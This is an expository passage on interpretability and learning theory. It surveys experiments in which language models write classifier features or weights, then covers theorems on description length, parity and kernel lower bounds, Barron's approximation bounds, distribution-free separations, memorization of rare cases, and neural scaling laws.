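Classifying news by topic doesn't necessarily require hidden steps, though. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the names of the four topics and a list of 2,000 common words, and had it write a weight for each word and topic without seeing any articles. The resulting table of about 8,000 numbers was right 84.5 percent of the time on a larger test set. The table is long for a readable model, but a reader can check one entry at a time, such as whether a word's weight for "sports" is sensible.

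### Attempts on photographs

The best result so far for image features written as code comes from photographs of scars. Keloids are scars that grow beyond the original wound, while hypertrophic scars stay within it, and the two can look alike. In *ScaFE*, Wang and Ye (2026) had GPT-4.1 search the medical literature and write programs that measure visible properties such as colour and texture. The model had no access to the photographs. It revised its programs over three rounds, using only error messages, counts of right and wrong answers, and the importance of each feature as feedback.

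The data were 600 photographs from three hospitals, and each test used a hospital that had supplied no training data:

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Features fixed in advance, with a random forest | 61.3% |
| ResNet-18, fine-tuned | 64.2% |
| BiomedCLIP (medical image network) with a linear classifier | 71.0% |
| Programs written by GPT-4.1, first round only | 73.8% |
| Programs after three rounds, with a random forest | 81.0% |

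Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two kinds of scar. The first and last rows use the same kind of classifier, so the improvement of almost 20 points came from the features. This is good evidence that more work on features can improve accuracy in a narrow task, especially where doctors already have names for the properties that matter. It is weaker evidence about the limits of networks, because they had only 400 photographs to learn from in each test, and a method that uses medical knowledge has a large advantage with so few examples.

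Researchers have also started working with sound. *Adaptive Discovery of Interpretable Audio Attributes with Multimodal LLMs for Low-Resource Classification* (2026) uses language models that accept audio to look for readable attributes when labelled recordings are scarce.

Ok and Lee had Claude Opus 5.5 write the weights of eight small networks for CIFAR-10, a set of ordinary photographs. Some of the networks had named colour and edge filters. They classified only 21 to 28 percent of the pictures correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Networks of the same designs reached 49 to 71 percent when trained on 45,000 labelled pictures. But Claude had to write every weight itself and could not run code on the pictures. Sen and colleagues, by contrast, fitted a classifier to their hand-designed features and reached 65 percent. The experiment with Claude is therefore better evidence about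 setting weights without feedback than about writing features.

A fairer test would let a current model write, run and revise features for such photographs, and then fit a classifier to those features. LeaPR did this for digits with much weaker models. The test would also have to let features build on one another, as the layers of a deep network do. Poesia and Sampaio note that LeaPR instead computes every feature directly from the input.

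Ok and Lee's accuracy rose to 96.1 percent when they replaced the pixels with the output of DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels. They sorted its descriptions of image patches into 256 types. For each type, Claude looked at five pictures that contained it, named the objects and counted the classes. The resulting table has 2,570 numbers, and anyone can read it. A model trained on the same patch types with 100 labelled pictures was almost as accurate, at 95.8 percent, so nearly all of the object recognition happened inside DINOv2.

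## What can be proved about tasks without a short feature list

The evidence so far comes from attempts to find short feature lists, and when one attempt fails, a better one might still succeed. A theorem could prove that no short list exists. Mathematicians have proved several theorems that seem to do this, but each proves a narrower claim than "recognising cars has no short feature list".

### Most tasks have no short description

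The simplest theorem comes from counting. There are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, black-and-white pictures of 5 by 5 pixels. A yes-or-no task assigns an answer to each picture, so there are about 2 to the power of 34 million possible tasks. Since m bits can describe at most 2^m tasks, nearly all of these tasks need about 34 million bits, or 4 megabytes, which is as long as a list of the answers. If a description may be wrong on 5 percent of the pictures, it covers every task within that margin, but most tasks still need about 3 megabytes.

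Almost all of these tasks are unlike recognising a car, because changing a single pixel changes the answer about half the time. Knowing the answers for some pictures doesn't help with the rest, so nobody could learn such a task from examples.

Tasks that networks have learned are different, because they can be described far more briefly than by listing every answer. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 1.2 million bits, so a full list would have 2 to the power of 1.2 million entries, one for each possible image. A network that performs the task in 20 megabytes is tiny by comparison. Counting can't show whether those 20 megabytes could be reduced to a thirty-page description.

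A proof about one particular task would be more useful, but here there is an obstacle. The length of the shortest program that produces something is its Kolmogorov complexity, and C(ε) is a version of this that allows some error. Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that, beyond a certain length, nobody can prove that any particular thing has high Kolmogorov complexity. His argument carries over to classification:

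1. Suppose someone could prove that a certain task, written out as a table of inputs and labels, has no description shorter than a million characters.
2. Write a program that generates every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checks whether each one is a valid proof of such a statement about some table.
3. When the program finds a proof, have it classify inputs by looking them up in that table.
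4. The program now performs the task perfectly. It needs only a proof checker, a list of axioms and a few more lines, perhaps ten pages in all. The task therefore has a short description, and the statement was false.

So if the axioms of mathematics prove only true statements, no such proof exists. The program might run for longer than the age of the universe, but C(ε) doesn't count running time. Nearly every large table needs a long description, but no one can prove that any particular large table does.

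People can still prove that a task is compact by writing a short program for it. They can also prove lower bounds if they restrict the kinds of model allowed, for example by exhaustively listing the Rashomon set of small decision trees. The best-known lower-bound theorems allow only features chosen before the task is known.

### One feature set for many tasks

An input here is a list of d numbers, x₁ to x_d, each +1 or −1. A parity function multiplies a chosen subset of them together, so it is −1 when an odd number of the chosen entries are −1. There are 2^d subsets, so there are 2^d parity functions.

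Suppose a linear model combines any N features fixed in advance. On average over all the parities, the best weighted sum captures at most N/2^d of a parity function, where the fraction captured is one minus the mean squared error. To prove this, let ⟨f, g⟩ be the average of f(x)g(x) over all inputs. This average is 1 for a parity with itself and 0 for two different parities, because their product is another parity that is +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the other half. The parities are therefore perpendicular unit vectors in a space of 2^d dimensions.

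1. Replace the N features with at most N perpendicular functions u₁, u₂ and so on, each of length one, that allow the same weighted sums.
2. The captured share of a parity χ is ⟨u₁, χ⟩² + ⟨u₂, χ⟩² + …
3. For any single u, the squares ⟨u, χ⟩² over all 2^d parities add up to 1, by Pythagoras's theorem.
4. The captured shares of all the parities therefore add up to at most N, and their average is at most N/2^d.

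With two entries, for example, the four parities are the constant 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. The features x₁ and x₂ reproduce two of these perfectly and the other two not at all, so the average is 2/4. With 30 entries and a million features, the average is about 0.1 percent.

*Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation* (Hsu, 2025) gives a more general version that also covers kernel methods, such as the support vector machine that Sen and colleagues used on clothing. Each stored example acts as one feature, so a kernel method that keeps the mean squared error below ε for every parity needs at least (1 − ε) × 2^d examples.

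A classifier only has to get the sign right, which is easier than matching the values. The dimension complexity of a collection of tasks is the smallest number of fixed features that lets a linear model get every sign right on every task. Jürgen Forster proved that for parities it is at least 2^(d/2). This bound is still exponential, but for 30 entries it is only about 33,000.

However, each parity has a short description, such as "multiply entries 3, 8 and 21", and any subset of the 30 entries can be written in 30 bits. The theorem limits how well one set of features can serve a billion different tasks, but a person can still write a short feature for any one of them.

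Hsu's bound depends strongly on the number of tasks. If each parity involves exactly three of 100 entries, there are only 161,700 parities, and the bound requires about 145,500 fixed features for an average squared error of 10 percent. A person could use all 161,700 products as the feature list, and each task would need only one of them.

Parities are also a poor example of what networks do well. Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, points out that researchers strongly believe the networks used in practice cannot learn parities efficiently, though solving a system of linear equations can recover them. Each labelled example gives one equation about which entries matter, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and slightly more than d examples are usually enough to solve for the subset. A network's failure to learn a task is therefore no better evidence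 than a person's failure that the task lacks a short description.

Someone who can choose the inputs can do it even more simply, by flipping one entry at a time and checking whether the label changes. The Haskins researchers found cues for consonants in a similar way. Hsu notes that when the inputs can be chosen, efficient algorithms exist even if some labels are wrong, but the limit on kernel methods stays the same.

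### Features that adapt to the task

A classic theorem in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Barron, 1993) compares fixed features with features that adjust to the function they have to match. It covers functions of d variables built from waves. For each function, C_f is the sum of the sizes of its waves, each multiplied by its frequency, so a function that wiggles a lot has a large C_f.

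A network with one layer of n units can then match the function with a squared error of at most a constant times

C_f²/n

This holds because such a function is an average of a huge number of smooth steps, each of which one unit can compute. If n steps are sampled at random from the right distribution, the error depends on n and hardly at all on how many steps there were to choose from, as in an opinion poll.

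Fixed features do much worse. For any n features chosen in advance, some function with C_f at most C has a squared error of at least a constant times

(C/d)² × n^(−2/d)

The proof uses the same argument as for parities, with waves in different directions as the perpendicular axes. With 100 variables, the exponent is only −0.02:

| Reduction in squared error | Adapted features needed | Fixed features needed |
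|---|---|---|
| To a half | 2 times as many | 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as many |
| To a tenth | 10 times as many | 10⁵⁰ times as many |

These figures compare how fast the two formulas fall but leave out the constants. The constant Barron proves for fixed features is tiny, so with 100 variables, the network's guaranteed error drops below the minimum for fixed features only when n reaches roughly a billion. Barron also warns that C_f can grow exponentially with the number of variables, in which case even the network needs an enormous number of units. The theorem shows only that good units exist, and Barron leaves open whether any algorithm can be proved to find them in a reasonable time.

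Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, object to counting units or weights at all. They give a formula with three adjustable numbers,

a × cos(b × cos(⌊c × x⌋))

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With suitable values of a, b and c, it can match any continuous function of x between 0 and 1 as closely as you like. The information has gone into the digits of the three numbers.

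When Mao and Xu count bits instead, no method fundamentally beats the classical ones. They attribute the good rates in results like Barron's to the small size of the function class, since a few bits are enough to specify any function in it fairly well. So Barron's theorem is about functions that already have short descriptions, and it shows that a fixed list of features is a bad way to represent them.

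Random features make the contrast sharper. They are what a network has before training, when its weights are still random, and a linear model can combine them without changing them. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, asked how many it takes to imitate a single unit of the common kind that outputs a weighted sum or zero, whichever is larger. For a squared error of at most 1/50 on bell-curve inputs, they prove that some such unit requires

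(number of features) × (largest weight) ≥ e^(cd)/(200d⁴)

for a positive constant c. Either the number of features or the weights must therefore grow exponentially with d. Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that the number must grow even if the weights can be any size, but they don't prove it. The unit being imitated has only d + 1 numbers, and ordinary training can usually find them.

### Learning under every distribution of inputs

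Until recently, the theorems showing that training has an advantage were limited because each assumed a particular distribution of inputs, such as a bell curve. Feldman, Kamath and Srebro (2026), in *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?*, asked whether the advantage would disappear if the network had to succeed under every distribution. Two papers that autumn showed that it would not.

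Patel (2026), in *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*, found a suitable collection of tasks. The input has m blocks of m² bits each. Each task sets conditions for every block, such as "bits 3 and 17 are on and bit 40 is off", and the answer is yes if at least one block meets all its conditions. Patel's algorithm learns these tasks from statistics about the examples, and the resources it needs grow more slowly than the dimension complexity, which is exponential in m. Barzilai then proved that a two-layer network trained in a fairly standard way can learn the same tasks.

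Each of these tasks has a readable description, a short list of rules like those CORELS and CLIPPER produce. With ten blocks there are 1,000 bits, and each bit must be on, must be off or doesn't matter, so a complete description takes at most 1,585 bits, about 200 bytes. As with parities, the large number applies to a single feature set that has to serve every task in the collection.

Barzilai's proof also shows what the network learns. Training begins with a single step on a batch of examples, with random noise that makes different units respond to different small groups of "yes" examples. If all the examples in a group meet the conditions for block 4, none of them can have a bit that violates those conditions. After the step, a useful unit in effect stores the bit values that appear in none of its group's examples, and it counts how many of them appear in a new input. A low count suggests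 that the input meets the conditions. The rest of training finds weights for combining the counts.

In this artificial case, training finds features that people can name afterwards. A person could also have thought of the procedure, which is to collect a few positive examples, note what they all lack, and count how much of it the new case has.

The gap is asymptotic and would not show up in practice. The network's training time is at most about exp(m^(2/3) × log²(m/ε)), while the number of fixed features is at least 2^(cm) for some constant c. If all the unspecified constants are 1, the bound on training time is smaller than the bound on features only when m exceeds about 230 million, where inputs are longer than 10²⁵ bits.

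The result also depends on requiring every answer to be right for every task. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (Karchmer and Malach, 2025) proves nearly the opposite for approximate answers. If gradient descent can learn a collection of tasks under every distribution of inputs, then random features can approximate most of those tasks. For a given numerical precision, the number of features needed is at most polynomial in the number of training steps and weights.

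Both theorems can be true because one is about perfect answers for all the tasks and the other is about good answers for most of them. Karchmer and Malach take their result as a reason to think that a network's advantage usually comes from the particular inputs it receives. For example, parities are very hard for networks to learn when every entry is a fair coin toss and much easier when the coins are biased. If Karchmer and Malach are right, a theorem explaining why networks beat hand-designed features on photographs would have to include facts about photographs.

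### Rare cases

Photographs contain many unusual things. Vitaly Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that the main obstacle to accuracy is often a lack of examples of rare cases, rather than errors in the labels. A model may then have to memorise some examples, which means it gets them right only because they were in the training set.

Suppose 10,000 rare kinds of picture each make up one picture in 100,000, so together they account for 10 percent of all pictures. In a training set of 100,000 pictures, about 3,700 of these kinds will appear exactly once. Those kinds make up 3.7 percent of new pictures. A model that discards single examples as noise has to guess on these, while one that stores them may get them right.

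The conclusion follows only if nothing else in the data helps with the rare kinds. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical data sets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can use memorised rare features together to handle combinations it has never seen. If so, a feature list could be much shorter than the number of cases it covers.

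A power law turns Lillicrap and Kording's informal argument about heavy tails into a calculation. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, starting with the most often used. The k-th piece is useful with a probability proportional to

k^(−(α+1))

If every piece reduces the error by the same amount whenever it is useful, the error left after learning n pieces is proportional to the total frequency of all the others. That total is roughly proportional to n^(−α). To halve the remaining error, a model therefore needs 2^(1/α) times as many pieces:

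| α | Pieces needed to halve the error | Pieces needed to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 0.4 | 6 times as many | 320 times as many |
| 0.083 | 4,200 times as many | 10¹² times as many |

The last value comes from real language models. Michaud and colleagues measured how the error in predicting text fell as networks grew, and found an exponent of about 0.083 for the six smallest of seven Pythia models. The largest didn't fit the curve. To treat this exponent as α, they assume that each piece takes up the same number of weights. If that is right, a list of 1,000 pieces would have to grow to about 4.2 million to halve the remaining error.

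But a power law doesn't by itself make a task incompressible. Michaud and colleagues also built an artificial task out of 500 parities, each involving three of 100 bits, with part of the input indicating which parity to compute. Some parities came up far more often than others, with α = 0.4. As the networks grew, they learned individual parities quite suddenly, but the average error fell smoothly along a power law. The whole task still fits on a few pages, as 500 lines with three numbers each, although a researcher who saw only the smooth curve might have expected an endless list.

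The curve can also arise without any power law in the features. A network that stores more features than it has units must let them overlap, and the overlaps cause errors. In a layer m units wide, the squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/m, so doubling the width should halve this error. In the experiments in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), networks with heavy overlap roughly followed a power law regardless of how common or rare the individual features were.

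This rival explanation also has limits. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the predicted exponent changes when some features are much rarer than others, and measurements at a language model's output don't establish what causes the pattern in the rest of the network. In support of Michaud and colleagues, *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) uses a mathematical model of the data to derive power-law frequencies like those they assumed. The smooth improvement of large networks is therefore weak evidence for a long list of features. Counting how often different things occur in photographs would be a more direct test.

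### Why training data is not a feature list

There is one upper limit on C(ε) that everybody has to accept. If a computer does its arithmetic in exactly the same way each time, the training code, the random seed and the training data together determine every weight of the trained network. They are therefore a complete description of it:

C(ε) ≤ length of the code + length of the data

where ε is the network's error rate. For Go, this limit is very small, because the program generates its own data. For photographs it is usually useless. ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs take up about 140 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as AlexNet's 60 million weights at two bytes each.

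The limit is more interesting for someone who already has the photographs. Each label picks one of 1,000 categories, which takes about 10 bits, so all the labels fit in 1.5 megabytes, about an eightieth of the space the weights need. Everything AlexNet learned about the categories therefore comes from a short program, 1.5 megabytes of human labels, and photographs that anyone can look at.

Each of these parts is readable, but they aren't a list of features in the usual sense. Under the definition of C(ε), they form a single extractor that trains a network, runs it on the new photograph and outputs the label, so it is "is a car" again. To follow one prediction, a reader would first have to work through all of the training. No training photograph corresponds to a property of the new one. Each changed millions of weights slightly, so a reader can't pick out the few photographs that matter for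 a particular car.

Stored examples can serve as features in other models. A program that labels a photograph by finding the most similar one in its collection can show that photograph to the user. ProtoPNet does this with images of bird parts.

A definition of compactness meant for human readers should therefore limit the number of steps per prediction as well as the length of the description. Let C(ε, t) be the length of the shortest description of a model that has an error of at most ε and makes each prediction in at most t steps. If t is a few hundred, a patient person could work through a whole prediction, and the training data no longer qualifies as a description.

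Chaitin's obstacle no longer applies either, because the program that searches through proofs would take far more than t steps. For a task given as a finite table of labelled photographs, someone could in principle prove that no short program works by checking every one. But there are far too many to check one by one, and nobody has found a shortcut that works for photographs.
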